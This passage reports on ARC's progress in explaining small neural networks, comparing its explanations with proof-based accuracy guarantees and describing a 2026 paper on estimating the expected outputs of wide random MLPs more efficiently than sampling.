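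The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. In a 432-parameter network, its researchers worked out what several neurons compute, including a running maximum of the inputs, but they couldn't turn this into an estimate of accuracy as efficient as random testing. That network is much smaller than the ones for which Gross and colleagues proved guarantees, but ARC's standard is stricter, since a proof that a network is at least 70% accurate can leave a lot about it unexplained.

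*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success with networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure that a method designed for random weights would miss. The paper suggests that finding this structure will probably require access to the training process as well as the finished weights.
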